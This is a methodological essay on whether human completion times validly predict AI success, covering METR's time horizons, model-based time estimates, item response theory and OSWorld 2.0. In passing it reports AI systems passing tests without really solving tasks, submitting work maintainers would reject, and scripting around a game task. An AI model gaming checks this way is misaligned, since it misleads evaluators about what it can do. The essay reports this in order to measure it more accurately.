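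The test was also small, with METR staff estimating times for 34 sessions, 26 of them their own. Even if all 34 were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation would run from about 0.68 to 0.91. GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff estimates and usually higher. METR gives several reasons why they were higher. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it assessed each session separately, so it didn't account for later sessions undoing the work. Staff also specialise in the tasks they do, which makes them faster than a generic experienced engineer. The prompt did specify an engineer with full context, but GPT-5 had little information about how much time that context saves.

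In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) used the language model gpt-5-mini to estimate how long a person would take to do the tasks that users send to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. They tested the model on 1,000 random problems from Codeforces, a competitive programming website. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest solvers and 0.69 with the site's difficulty score. The predictions were generally longer than the solvers' times, which Johnston and colleagues think is partly because the solvers were a select group of competitive programmers.

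That explanation could account for a very large gap. If solvers' times varied as much as METR's baselines do, the five fastest of 100 solvers would be about five times faster than the median, and the five fastest of 10,000 would be about 15 times faster. Easy problems presumably attract more solvers, so these reference times probably also exaggerate the difference between easy and hard problems. The test can't show whether gpt-5-mini's estimates are too long or too short for an ordinary experienced programmer.

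Johnston and colleagues conclude only that gpt-5-mini can tell simple tasks from complicated ones, and the correlations support that. Their headline result is that the share of individual users who sent at least one request worth eight hours of human work rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. This result also depends on how accurately the model identifies eight-hour requests, and self-contained programming puzzles are a poor test of that. Because one such request is enough for a user to be counted, users who send more requests also give the model more chances to overestimate one.

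Epoch AI, a research organisation, is more cautious with similar predictions. It calls them noisy, takes the median of several results and reports only broad ranges. Broad ranges suit the accuracy found so far, which is enough to distinguish a ten-minute task from a day's work but not a one-hour task from a two-hour task.

### Why predictions bunch together

Claude's predictions in Anthropic's test covered too narrow a range. They were too long for short tasks and too short for long ones. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, measure this with a "compression exponent", β, in the equation

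log(predicted time) = α + β log(actual time) + error

This is the same as the calibration slope. At β = 0.5, if one task takes ten times as long as another, its predicted time is only about three times as long.

A good predictor can still compress its estimates. Someone who knows almost nothing about a task should guess near the average. When predictions minimise squared error on a log scale, their slope against actual time on that scale equals the square of the correlation between the two. For a correlation of 0.46, the slope is 0.21, so a tenfold difference in actual time would become a difference of only about 1.6 times in the predictions.

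Stretching such predictions back to the full range also stretches their errors. In the example, restoring the slope to 1 would make the typical error almost twice as large as giving every task the same average time would. Evaluators need more information about each task to make better predictions.

Newer models don't always compress the range of times they predict. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked three AI agents to forecast how long they would take on 222 tasks, then timed them. The exponent was 0.89 for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. The forecasts were still typically off by a factor of 2.6 to 3.8, and were mostly too high. These are machine running times, so they aren't direct evidence about predictions of human time.

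### Prompts and prior exposure

The wording of a prompt can greatly change predictions. In a preliminary study by Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, Claude Fable 5 predicted times about four times as long when asked about a skilled human professional as when asked about itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Smaller changes seem to matter less. Anthropic tried several descriptions of the worker, such as "skilled professional" and "employee with appropriate skills", on 1,800 conversations each, and the log correlations between versions were 0.89 to 0.93. However, these correlations would be the same if one wording doubled every estimate, so evaluators should also compare the averages.

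Many prompts also contain anchors. For one comparison in *BRIDGE*, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 estimated times for the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The prompt listed reference times, ranging from 5–15 minutes for typos and obvious bugs to more than 240 minutes for architectural changes, with boundaries that match the benchmark's own time labels. A model could produce plausible times from that list without understanding much about the tasks. The prompt also included an instruction to "err slightly toward higher estimates when uncertain". This could raise nearly every estimate, because reading only the issue leaves the time uncertain for almost any task.

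An evaluator can test how much the reference points matter by having the model predict times for the same tasks three times: with the original reference points, with all of them doubled, and with none. If doubling the reference points nearly doubles the predictions, the model is basing its predicted times on those given in the prompt.

Prior exposure is harder to detect. SWE-bench's issues and their fixes are public, and a language model may have seen both in training. Like an annotator who has read the solution, it might then underestimate how long someone would spend finding it. A model that has seen the benchmark's time labels could also repeat them. Codeforces publishes difficulty scores next to its problems, so gpt-5-mini's 0.69 could partly reflect memorized scores. The best protection is to test predictions on private tasks, or on tasks written after the model's training data ends.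 A clear drop in accuracy on those tasks would suggest that the earlier results depended on exposure.

### Inferring times from AI results

*BRIDGE* introduces a method that starts with a table of which AI systems succeeded at which tasks and does not use the task descriptions. The table draws on METR's 170 tasks and four other benchmarks, and about half of its cells have a result. Where METR ran a system several times on a task, the result counts as a success if at least half of the runs succeeded.

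The next step is to fit a two-parameter model from item response theory to the table:

p(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

This step uses no human times and gives each system an ability θ and each task a difficulty b. A system whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of success. Each task also has a second parameter, a, which sets how sharply that chance rises as ability increases.

The difficulty scores have no natural unit, so *BRIDGE* ties them to minutes with a straight line through METR's tasks:

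log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explains 81% of the variance in log human time (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplies the time by about 2.26. For a new task, the evaluator estimates its difficulty, b, from the AI results and uses the line to convert b to a human time. If a difficulty of 0 meant ten minutes, a difficulty of 3 would mean 10 × 2.26³, or about 115 minutes.

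An R² of 0.81 can still leave large errors on individual tasks, because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If the tasks were spread evenly on a log scale, the typical error for a single task would be a factor of about 4.3, and only about 37% of the predictions would be within a factor of two.

Moving from one benchmark to another adds uncertainty, since only systems that attempted both can link their difficulty scores directly. The paper lists six systems that attempted both METR's tasks and SWE-bench Verified, the newest being Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It lists only one, GPT-4o, that attempted both METR's tasks and Cybench, a set of hacking-competition challenges. The other Cybench results connect to METR's human times only through further benchmarks. The method also assigns each system a single ability score for all kinds of work. If AI systems are unusually good at fixing bugs in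 popular open-source projects, the method will underestimate how long every SWE-bench task takes people.

### How the two methods compared

On SWE-bench Verified, *BRIDGE* sorted the predictions into the benchmark's four time bands and checked them against the annotators' labels. The last row, added here for comparison, shows the result of giving every task the most common label.

| Method | Tasks in the correct band | Kappa |
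|---|---|---|
| BRIDGE | 41.6% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 36.0% | 0.10 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.6% | 0.003 |
| Always "15 minutes to 1 hour" | 52.2% | 0 |

The AI-based method beat both language models, and its median prediction rose with each band. But it put fewer tasks in the right band than giving the same answer for all 500 tasks would have. Its kappa of 0.23 means that its predictions carried a little information about individual tasks.

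The comparison was harsh on GPT-5.2, which scored very poorly. Labelling every task "1 to 4 hours" would have scored about 8%, so GPT-5.2 probably put most tasks far above their labels. Its prompt told it to lean high and to include time for writing tests and checking for side effects, which OpenAI's annotators were not told to include. METR's baselines on four of the quickest tasks suggested that the labels may also be too short.

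The AI-based method takes its minutes from the same METR baselines, so its predictions for SWE-bench should generally be longer than the labels. Instead they centre on roughly 4 to 15 minutes, although more than half of the tasks have labels above 15 minutes. This may be because the AI systems had seen the code before, or because passing the tests takes less work than finishing the job. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI solutions that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. If AI systems get credit for unfinished work, the tasks will look easier and the predicted times will be shorter than a maintainer would expect.

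The AI-based method's results look much better on Cybench, where 12 of its 13 predictions were within a factor of two of the recorded human time. Its R² was 0.45, against 0.19 and −0.60 for the two language models. A negative R² means that the predictions were less accurate than giving every task the average time. *BRIDGE* also reports that both language models put the tasks in roughly the right order and consistently overestimated, so a single correction factor might have removed much of their error. Only the AI-based method was calibrated on METR's 170 tasks, so a fairer test would calibrate the language models on them too.

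There are also only thirteen tasks, so the true share within a factor of two could be as low as 64%. The human time here is the first-solve time, which is how long the fastest team in the competition took. The language models had to estimate the time for one experienced researcher working alone, who would normally need longer. METR's baseliners would normally need longer too, so the close match of the AI-based predictions is hard to interpret. They may predict the winning team's time well but be too short for anyone else.

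For the two remaining benchmarks, *BRIDGE* had no human times to check its predictions against. On MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, it counted a valid entry, an above-median score and a medal as separate tasks. It predicted 4 to 64 hours for most of the medals and far less for most of the valid entries, which is at least a sensible order. On GDPval, a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, the most common prediction was only about 4 to 15 minutes. Gemini 3 Pro graded those tasks without seeing an expert's answer, and lenient grading would shorten the predicted times.

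Evaluators most need the method for the longest tasks in a suite, which are the hardest to time, but it works worst on these because they are also the most likely to have no AI successes. If every system fails a task, the results give only a lower limit on its difficulty, as failed baselines do. *BRIDGE* left such tasks out of its Cybench comparison for this reason.

### Why inferred times can't validate themselves

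Suppose two tasks each take people one hour. AI systems of a certain ability solve the first 90% of the time and the second 10% of the time, perhaps because the second involves reading a badly drawn diagram. With a = 2 for both tasks and the line from *BRIDGE*, the inferred time for the second task would be six times that for the first, for example about two and a half hours compared with 25 minutes. A graph of success against inferred time would then show the pattern assumed in calculating time horizons, with AI systems succeeding less often on tasks with longer times. But human time explains none of the difference in success, because people take an hour on both tasks.

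A time inferred from AI results is AI difficulty converted into minutes. It will predict AI success whether or not human time does, so it can't be evidence that human time has predictive validity. Inferring the times from one group of AI systems and testing them on another doesn't solve this problem. Accurate predictions would show that the same tasks are hard for different systems, which could be true even if human time were irrelevant.

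METR measured or estimated the human times behind the R² of 0.81 separately from the AI results, so that figure is not circular in this way. It is evidence about METR's tasks. The predictions for other benchmarks assume the same relationship, so they can't confirm it.

The objection also means that the trend in *BRIDGE* adds no evidence that its estimates in minutes are right. *BRIDGE* finds that the best systems' time horizons double about every six months, and presents the match with METR's results as independent validation. But at a 50% success rate, the horizon is a system's ability converted into minutes with the same line, and each doubling equals an increase of 0.85 units in ability. The trend does add evidence that AI ability has grown steadily on more benchmarks.

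Evaluators can also introduce circularity when they clean their data. Suppose that the natural logarithms of the human times in a suite have a standard deviation of 2, and that those of the AI-inferred times scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1.2, or a factor of 3.3. The R² between the two would be 0.74. Dropping every task where the two times differ by more than a factor of four would remove a quarter of the suite and raise R² to 0.88 without making any human time more accurate. Changing the human times to match the AI results would have a similar effect.

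AI results are still useful for deciding which human times to recheck. The people rechecking them should not know what the AI results imply, and they should also recheck a random sample of the tasks that raised no concern. Otherwise the evaluator will find only the errors that hide a relationship between human time and AI success, and miss those that exaggerate it.

### What agreement shows, and investigating a disagreement

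Agreement between methods is most convincing when they use different information. A language model and a human annotator who read the same short description can both miss a dependency that it doesn't mention, and the model may have learned from people's estimates. If a time inferred from AI results also matches, a shared misreading of the description is less likely to explain the agreement. But if a task looks easy and its solution is public, all three estimates could still be too low, because the annotator and the model have seen the answer and the AI systems have memorised it. One careful human baseline can confirm the absolute minutes better than any of these matches.

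Large disagreements are common even when nothing is wrong. Suppose an expert estimates 30 minutes for a task, a language model predicts two hours, and the AI results imply ten hours. If expert estimates are typically off by a factor of two and AI-inferred times by a factor of 4.3, the two would differ by a factor of 20 or more on about one task in 16 by chance. In a suite of 200 tasks, about a dozen would have gaps this large, and it makes sense to review the largest first.

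The evaluator should first check that the expert and the language model answered the same question. The expert may have pictured a maintainer, while the model's prompt described someone with "moderate familiarity" with the code. Asking both the same question, without anchors, could close much of the gap between the 30-minute and two-hour estimates.

The evaluator next checks the records of the AI attempts, which show why the systems failed. A missing file, a refusal to do security work or a test that rejects correct answers would make a half-hour task look like a ten-hour one. If AI systems instead easily solve a task that an expert estimates at ten hours, the evaluator should look for memorised solutions, ways the systems passed the tests without solving the task, and work that passes but that a maintainer would not accept.

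If the records don't explain the disagreement, someone has to do the task. Timing two people who haven't seen any of the predictions would usually show whether it takes closer to 30 minutes or ten hours. If both finish in about half an hour and the task is sound, the expert was right, and AI systems are bad at something people can do quickly. The evaluator should keep the 30-minute estimate and count the AI failures, because a suite that drops such tasks or relabels them as long will overstate how well human time predicts AI success.

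## Testing whether longer software tasks are harder for AI

The time-horizon formula assumes that AI systems fail more often on tasks that take people longer. This may not hold even if the human times are accurate, because different things can be hard for people and AI systems.

Kwa and colleagues found a counterexample when they altered one of their own tasks. The original task was to answer a question about "the AR report" by searching a set of folders. In the altered version, the question didn't name the report, and the folders and files had meaningless names. People took 53 minutes on the altered version, compared with 24 on the original. With o1's horizon of 39 minutes and a slope of β = 1, the formula predicts that its success rate would fall from 62% to 42%, but it rose from 34% to 50%. On the original task, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the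 report was named "ARA report", and guessed. Without a name to search for, it searched more widely and found the report more often. METR made only about a hundred runs across the two versions, so the rise could be luck, but the results would be hard to reconcile with a 20-point fall.

Both human times were measured, and more baselines would not have helped. People were slow because they had to open many files, while o1 had trouble with one misleading phrase.

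### METR's R² of 0.83

Across the whole of METR's 2025 suite, longer tasks were clearly harder for AI. Kwa and colleagues averaged each task's success rate over all the AI systems and plotted it against the logarithm of human time. A straight line explained 83% of the variation (R² = 0.83), and average success fell by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of human time. This is good evidence that human time has predictive validity. But evaluators should expect a much weaker relationship when predicting how one system will do on one task, because the calculation uses averages and an enormous range of task lengths.

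Averaging results over many runs raises R² by removing noise. Suppose a suite has equal numbers of short and long tasks, and a system has an 80% chance of success on every short task and a 20% chance on every long one. Length then fully determines the system's chance of success, so R² is 1 when success rates are averaged over many runs. With a single run per task, R² is only 0.36, because each result is either a success or a failure. Averaging over different systems also hides their individual strengths and weaknesses.

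Kwa and colleagues compared pairs of AI systems and found that the two systems' success rates across tasks had an average correlation of 0.71. After adjusting for what each task's length predicted, the correlation was still 0.38. It should have been close to zero if human time captured all the difficulty that systems have in common. AI systems evidently tend to fail the same tasks for reasons that length doesn't explain.

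The range of task lengths matters even more, and it also affects rank correlation and agreement among estimators. Almost every system does well on the SWAA tasks, METR's shortest. The twelve systems with published results on both SWAA and HCAST averaged 96% on SWAA and 31% on HCAST. A line joining two clusters that far apart would fit well even if human time explained little within either cluster.

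A commenter on *How to game the METR plot*, an essay that criticises METR's method, checked this by reanalysing METR's public data. Without SWAA, R² fell from 0.83 to 0.51, and with HCAST alone it was 0.48. The slope barely changed, from 7.2 to 7.6 percentage points per doubling, so the relationship doesn't depend on the very short tasks. Part of the fall in R² comes from the narrower range of task lengths. If tasks were spread evenly on a log scale and the scatter around the line stayed the same, raising the shortest length from one second to one minute would by itself reduce R² from 0.83 to about 0.67. METR's tasks aren't spread evenly, so the remaining drop to 0.51 isn't strong evidence of another cause. An R² of about 0.5 is still the more relevant figure for judging time estimates, because estimating how long a five-second task takes doesn't require an expert.

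Other collections of software tasks may not show the same pattern. METR's January note reports that on SWE-Lancer, a set of about 1,400 freelance jobs from the website Upwork, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and an AI system's success rate. The note describes this result as unexpected, because price had seemed a decent substitute for engineers' hours, and as still unexplained. Prices presumably also depend on the client's budget and urgency, so the result is weak evidence about human time. Timing people on a sample of the jobs would show whether price is a poor measure of human time or human time doesn't predict AI success on these jobs.

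### Difficulty scores from item response theory

An average success rate is a crude measure of AI difficulty, because it depends on which systems attempted the task. If only the strongest systems tried it, it will look easy. Item response theory avoids this by estimating ability and difficulty together. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, has no separate slope for each task:

log-odds of success = ability − difficulty

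A system with an ability of 2 has an 88% chance of completing a task with a difficulty of 0, while one with an ability of 0 has a 50% chance.

More elaborate versions, such as one in a textbook chapter from the Stanford AIMS Lab, also give each task a guessing parameter, the chance that a system with no ability succeeds. Guessing matters for SWAA's multiple-choice questions, where random answers can score 25%. According to Kwa and colleagues, ignoring guessing affects only the horizons of GPT-2 and GPT-3.

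METR's formula uses log human time as the difficulty score and gives a slope to each system instead of each task. It has far fewer parameters as a result, since there are many more tasks than systems. The formula also lets METR calculate each system's horizon from that system's results alone, whereas in item response theory a new system can shift every task's difficulty and therefore every system's score.

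METR's formula treats human time and difficulty as the same thing, so it can't identify tasks whose human time is a poor guide to their difficulty. Testing whether human time predicts difficulty requires difficulty scores calculated without that assumption. *BRIDGE* calculated such scores and found that they rose roughly linearly with log human time.

### One curve for every system

Nguyen and Fithian looked more closely at the shape of that relationship in October 2026. They used METR's 228 tasks, which belong to 79 families, and results from 26 AI systems. The core of their fuller model is:

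log(p / (1 − p)) = A − β × D

D = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

Here p is the chance of success, A is the system's ability, D is the task's difficulty, and t is its human time. The function f converts human time into the typical difficulty of tasks of that length. METR's formula amounts to assuming that f is a straight line and that both effects are zero, though it also lets β differ between systems. Nguyen and Fithian assume only that f is a smooth curve that never falls as tasks get longer.

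Nguyen and Fithian fitted one curve for all the systems. In its March note, METR had fitted a separate flexible curve to each system, but these predicted no better than simpler formulas. Nguyen and Fithian think this was probably because METR fitted them separately. A single system has too few results to estimate a flexible curve reliably, but the combined results of 26 systems on the same tasks can show where difficulty rises and where it doesn't.

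The family effect is a single number for how much the features shared by a family's tasks raise or lower their difficulty. If AI systems are bad at making crosswords, for example, crosswords of every size will be harder for them than the human times predict. The task effect is the difference between a task's difficulty and what its length and family predict.

Repeated runs by one system on one task have even more similar results than tasks in the same family. In METR's data, the system succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of these sets of runs. If the runs were independent, with the success rate predicted from task length, the figure would be only about 60%. Nguyen and Fithian add a parameter for this correlation so that the model doesn't count eight near-identical results as eight independent pieces of evidence. An evaluator testing human time as a measure of difficulty should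 therefore usually spend money on more tasks before more runs.

### Testing on new families

A flexible curve will always fit its training data better than a straight line. Nguyen and Fithian therefore split the 79 task families into five groups, fitted each model to four of them, predicted the results for the fifth, and repeated this until every group had been held out. Splitting by individual task would have made the test too easy, since a system's results on a 3×3 crossword are a good guide to its results on a 5×5 one.

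They scored the predictions in several ways. The Brier score is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. A prediction of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the system succeeds and 0.64 if it fails. Another score evaluates the time horizon directly. For a 50% horizon, the penalty is the same for each failure on a task shorter than the horizon and each success on a longer one. For an 80% horizon, the penalty for a failure on a shorter task is four times the penalty for a success on a longer one.

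In METR's March note, the best predictor was a straight line with one slope shared by all systems. The curve did better than that line on all 12 combinations of four scores and three ways of weighting the families. These 12 results all come from the same tasks and largely measure the same thing, so they are less decisive than they sound. For most individual systems, the improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. Most of it came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, because of the curve's shape.

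### The flat stretch from 2 to 30 minutes

The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, tasks that took people 25 minutes were only slightly harder for AI systems than tasks that took 3 minutes.

A small gain in ability can therefore greatly lengthen a system's horizon in this stretch. Suppose that β = 1 and that each doubling of human time adds 0.1 to a task's difficulty in the flat stretch and 0.8 above it. These numbers are invented, but they follow the pattern that Nguyen and Fithian found. A tenfold increase in human time is about 3.3 doublings.

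| Rise in time horizon | Gain in ability | New success rate on a task that the system used to complete 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes to 30 minutes | 0.33 | 37% |
| 30 minutes to 5 hours | 2.7 | 86% |

On the logarithmic axis of METR's plot, the two rises look identical. In Nguyen and Fithian's results, systems with horizons of 4 and 15 minutes have similar chances of success at every task length plotted, from 15 seconds to 16 hours.

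Allowing for the flat stretch moved the horizons of some affected systems, mostly from the GPT-4 era, outside METR's original 95% intervals. For the strongest systems, the straight line and the curve give almost the same success rates, so the correction changes estimates of past AI progress more than current measurements.

The cause of the flat stretch is unclear. It may come from the time baseliners spent reading instructions and working out how to submit. Two short tasks could easily differ in human time because one has longer instructions, which would make little difference to an AI system. An evaluator could test this explanation by subtracting the reading and submission time and fitting the curve again. The flat stretch could also come from the particular tasks METR happened to write at those lengths, in which case another suite might be flat somewhere else or not at all.

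There is some reason to doubt the straight part of the curve too, because METR relied on estimates for most of its longest tasks. An expert who estimates a task's length may partly be judging how hard it looks, and may know what AI systems struggle with. If so, the estimates themselves created some of the relationship between long human times and AI failure. Nguyen and Fithian also warn that the curve could flatten or steepen beyond the current limit of 30 hours, and that checking only a straight-line fit would not reveal this.

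### How much prediction is enough

Nguyen and Fithian propose a benchmark for judging the curve. They express log human time and AI difficulty in standard deviations and compare the curve with a straight line of slope 0.71. In these units, the share of the variation in difficulty that a straight line explains is its slope squared, so a slope of 0.71, or 1/√2, explains half. At that slope, the signal from human time equals the noise from everything else. A curve at least that steep passes. METR's suite does well overall but fails on tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes.

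This benchmark is a convention, and adding very short tasks both raises R² and makes the benchmark easier to pass. The R² of about 0.5 for the tasks over a minute would put them almost exactly on the benchmark, but that figure is based on average success rates, not difficulty scores.

Prediction is also only one item on Nguyen and Fithian's validity checklist. In plainer words, they ask:

1. Do the tasks represent the real work that the evaluator cares about?
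2. Can one ability score per system and one difficulty score per task describe the results well?
3. Does human time mean the same thing on every task, does it capture something worth knowing, and did someone measure it well?
4. Does human time predict AI difficulty, and therefore success?
5. Does the same multiple of human time mean the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale?

They assume that the answers to questions 1 to 3 are yes and test only the last two. But inaccurate times can make human time look like a worse predictor of AI success than it is. If many of the times between 2 and 30 minutes were wrong, the curve would flatten there even if true human time predicted AI success perfectly. An evaluator who finds a flat stretch should recheck the times before concluding that task length doesn't matter.

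### METR's plot as an ability score

Nguyen and Fithian also plotted their ability scores without converting them into minutes. When they stretched and shifted the scores to match METR's scale as closely as possible, the result was almost identical to METR's plot of time horizons (R² = 0.996) and visibly closer to it than their own corrected time horizons were.

This happens because METR fits its straight line to a system's results on the whole suite, so a flat stretch in one part of the range has little influence on it. Nguyen and Fithian argue that if the true relationship is curved, METR's figures are better described as ability scores than as time horizons. They would still be a useful record of progress, but a figure of "10 minutes" wouldn't mean that the system has even odds of completing a 10-minute task.

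*How to game the METR plot* reached a similar result with much less information. With β fixed at 0.7, it recovered the same steady upward trend from only each system's overall accuracy and the spread of task lengths. This works because, when β is fixed and every task has equal weight, the best-fitting horizon depends only on how many tasks the system completes, not on which ones. Randomly shuffling the human times among the tasks would therefore leave every horizon unchanged.

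So a smooth trend in time horizons is no evidence that longer tasks are harder for AI. The evidence comes from the slope, β, which would fall to around zero if an evaluator shuffled the times and then estimated β from the data.

### Messier tasks

METR has also tried to explain why some tasks are harder for AI than their length suggests. Kwa and colleagues suspected that AI systems do badly on "messy" work, so they listed 16 properties that make real jobs messier than typical benchmark tasks. These include mistakes that can't be undone, an environment that changes by itself, and no supplied way to check an answer. Two contractors and a researcher marked which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. The tasks had an average of 3.2 of the 16 properties, and none had more than 8. Kwa and colleagues think writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

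They then compared the messiness scores with how much AI systems' success on each HCAST task differed from what the task's length predicted. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. If length alone predicts a 60% success rate, the prediction for a task with three more points than usual would be about 36%. The scores explained a quarter of the variation in success that length did not explain (R² = 0.25).

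However, METR chose the properties partly because they seemed likely to trouble the AI systems of the time, and expected all of them to make tasks harder. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the relationship, and that adjustments based on the scores would work less well for much older or newer systems. The task with the scrambled file names shows that a messier version isn't always harder for an AI system. Messier tasks also tend to take people longer, so human time already reflects some of the messiness, which makes it difficult to separate the effects of messiness and human time.

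Messiness seems to affect how well AI performs more than how fast it improves. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks of under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points for both the messier and the tidier half.

### Running the test on another suite

The evaluator should start by plotting each system's success rate on every task against human time, with time on a logarithmic axis. Marking which collection each task comes from shows whether the relationship holds within each collection or only between them. The plot should also distinguish estimated times from measured ones.

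The next step is to fit three models. The first and simplest ignores human time and predicts that each system has the same success rate on every task. The second is the straight-line formula with one slope for all systems, and the third replaces the line with a shared curve. The first model provides the most direct test of whether the times are useful at all, though Nguyen and Fithian don't include it in their comparison.

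The evaluator then tests all three on task families that weren't used to fit them. With few families, it makes sense to leave out one at a time, as METR's March note does. If the straight line predicts no better than the model without human time, the times don't help predict results, however high R² was on the original data. If the curve clearly predicts better than the line, the evaluator should publish the curve alongside any time horizons. Refitting the curve to random samples of families will show whether a flat stretch is stable or depends on a handful of tasks.

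When results look odd in one range of task lengths, researchers need to check which tasks fall in that range. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's original suite had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded about 60% of the time on tasks of one to two hours and never on tasks of two to four hours. But the longer group had only six tasks, most of them hacking challenges. A model with a one-in-three chance of completing each task would still fail all six about one time in 11. The essay suggests that Anthropic may have been cautious about training its models in cybersecurity, in which case the gap would reflect the tasks' topic rather than their length.

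Individual outliers should be treated the same way. Two of the hardest HCAST tasks for their length require the AI system to work out a hidden function when each query counts against it. Kwa and colleagues cite them as examples of AI systems struggling without clear feedback. Because that difficulty is real, such tasks should stay in the suite with their times unchanged.

The evaluator can check the estimates by comparing tasks of similar length, some with estimated times and some with measured times, to see how far AI results scatter around the curve in each group. Much wider scatter among the tasks with estimated times would suggest that the estimates are adding error, or that the tasks nobody could baseline are unusual in other ways. Equal scatter is reassuring only if the estimators didn't know which tasks AI systems had failed.

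The whole test needs repeating when the tasks change. METR (2026) thinks the tasks added in *Time Horizon 1.1* are probably slightly different in difficulty from the old ones, even though both sets are mostly software. *OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that the pattern seen in software tasks only partly carries over to general computer use.

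## Where human time predicts AI success poorly

Most of the evidence that human time predicts AI success comes from software tasks. On general computer use, questions about videos, office work and freelance coding jobs, the relationship is weaker or missing. The things that slow people down on these tasks may not be what makes them hard for AI systems. But bad time estimates, a narrow range of task lengths or unreliable grading could produce the same result, so researchers need to check for these problems in each case before concluding that human time is a poor measure of difficulty.

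### Short tasks in OSWorld 2.0

OSWorld 2.0 (June 2026) consists of 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim using receipts from an email inbox, a bank's website and an old reimbursement portal. Annotators estimated that the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. OSWorld 2.0 compared each task's estimated time with the average partial score of five AI models, and called a task hard for AI if that average was below 30%.

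| Estimated human time | Tasks | Share that were hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 9 | 44.4% |
| 30 minutes to 2 hours | 61 | 57.4% |
| Over 2 hours | 38 | 76.3% |

*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that human time broadly tracks AI difficulty except on short tasks. Only 11.1% of the short tasks were easy for AI, meaning that the average score was above 70%. The task counts behind the paper's percentages are inferred, but no other split of the 108 tasks gives the same percentages.

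That 11.1% is one task out of nine. Four of the nine were hard, so the true share of hard tasks could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 79%. The cut-off for "easy" was also difficult to reach, because two of the models averaged only about 22% on the whole benchmark. If those two scored 40% on a task, the other three would need to average more than 90% for it to count as easy.

The proposed explanation is still plausible. People see things almost instantly, so looking adds little to a task's human time, even if seeing the same things is hard for a machine. In one task, a promotional pop-up keeps moving around a booking site. A person closes it easily, but an AI agent working from screenshots spends time deciding what to do, then clicks where the close button used to be. Another task is to black out every spider in a video game clip. Claude Opus 4.7 missed one and blacked out some of the background.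 A person checking the clip would probably notice these mistakes at once.

However, the strongest models did relatively well on the six tasks with constantly changing screens. GPT-5.5 completed half of them and Opus 4.7 a third, although neither completed more than about 18% of the whole benchmark. The other three models completed none, which pulled the averages down. GPT-5.5 passed one of the six, a browser game, by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys, so that pass is little evidence of whether it can react to a moving screen.

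The full completion rate did fall as tasks got longer. GPT-5.5 completed 24% of the tasks under 45 minutes, 17% of those between 90 and 137 minutes, and none over 163 minutes. Human time was therefore useful for predicting failure on the longest tasks, but there are too few short tasks to conclude much about them.

A better test would use several dozen short tasks with measured human times, and half the tasks would depend on quick reactions or visual checking. If AI systems fail those tasks much more often than the others that take humans the same time, the difference in difficulty is real. Researchers could also freeze the screen while the model computes its next action. A large increase in its success rate would show that timing was the obstacle.

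### METR's comparison across domains

In July 2025, METR applied its time-horizon method to nine existing benchmarks. It ran almost no new experiments and used whatever human times were available.

| Benchmark | Content | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming puzzles | An author's rough times for easy, medium and hard puzzles: 8, 20 and 40 minutes |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | An author's own times on 28 questions |
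| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | The average of two experts' time annotations |
| OSWorld (the original) | Short tasks on a desktop computer | The length of human demonstrations, adjusted for the human success rate |
| Video-MME | Questions about videos | The length of the video |

METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling a task's length multiplied the odds of failure by less than 1.28 for more than half the models. On METR's own software tasks, the factor is about 1.8.

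Video length predicts AI accuracy only weakly on Video-MME. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its accuracy would fall below 50% only on videos longer than 1,000 minutes. To check whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding a stronger relationship, METR ran GPT-4o-mini on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which records how much of each video a question depends on. Accuracy fell by about 0.9 percentage points with each doubling of the relevant footage, and the 95% interval included zero.

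These results use video length, and nobody timed people answering the questions. Questions about longer videos may not take people much longer, since a person can skip to the right scene and METR suspects that longer videos don't require more steps of reasoning. If so, human time could still predict AI success well. Timing people on a few hundred of the questions would show whether it does.

LiveCodeBench had the opposite problem, with AI success falling much more steeply as human time increased than it did on METR's own tasks. For the two slopes to match, hard puzzles would have to take people about 40 times as long as easy ones, but METR's rough estimates put the ratio at five. METR thinks the hard puzzles are harder in ways other than length. Whether or not that's right, a steep slope doesn't prove that the human time estimates are good.

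On GPQA Diamond, human time seemed to predict success for GPT-4 Turbo but not for the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, possibly because when a model gets nearly everything right, many of its remaining "errors" are mistakes in the answer key. Those mistakes could be as common on quick questions as on slow ones. METR proposed using item response theory to look for them. Checking the answer key for the questions that strong models miss would be more direct.

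An hour of human work can be far harder for AI in one domain than in another. METR found time horizons 40 to 100 times shorter on visual computer use than on software, so a model with a 100-minute horizon on software would have had a horizon of only 1 to 2.5 minutes on computer use. METR couldn't test whether human time predicts success within computer use, because it had only overall scores for OSWorld and so had to assume the same slope as on its software tasks.

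Some of the gap came from inaccurate mouse clicks, which OSWorld found in more than 75% of a sample of 550 failures. But time horizons were about as short on WebArena, where models could read a web page's underlying code, so clicking can't explain the whole gap.

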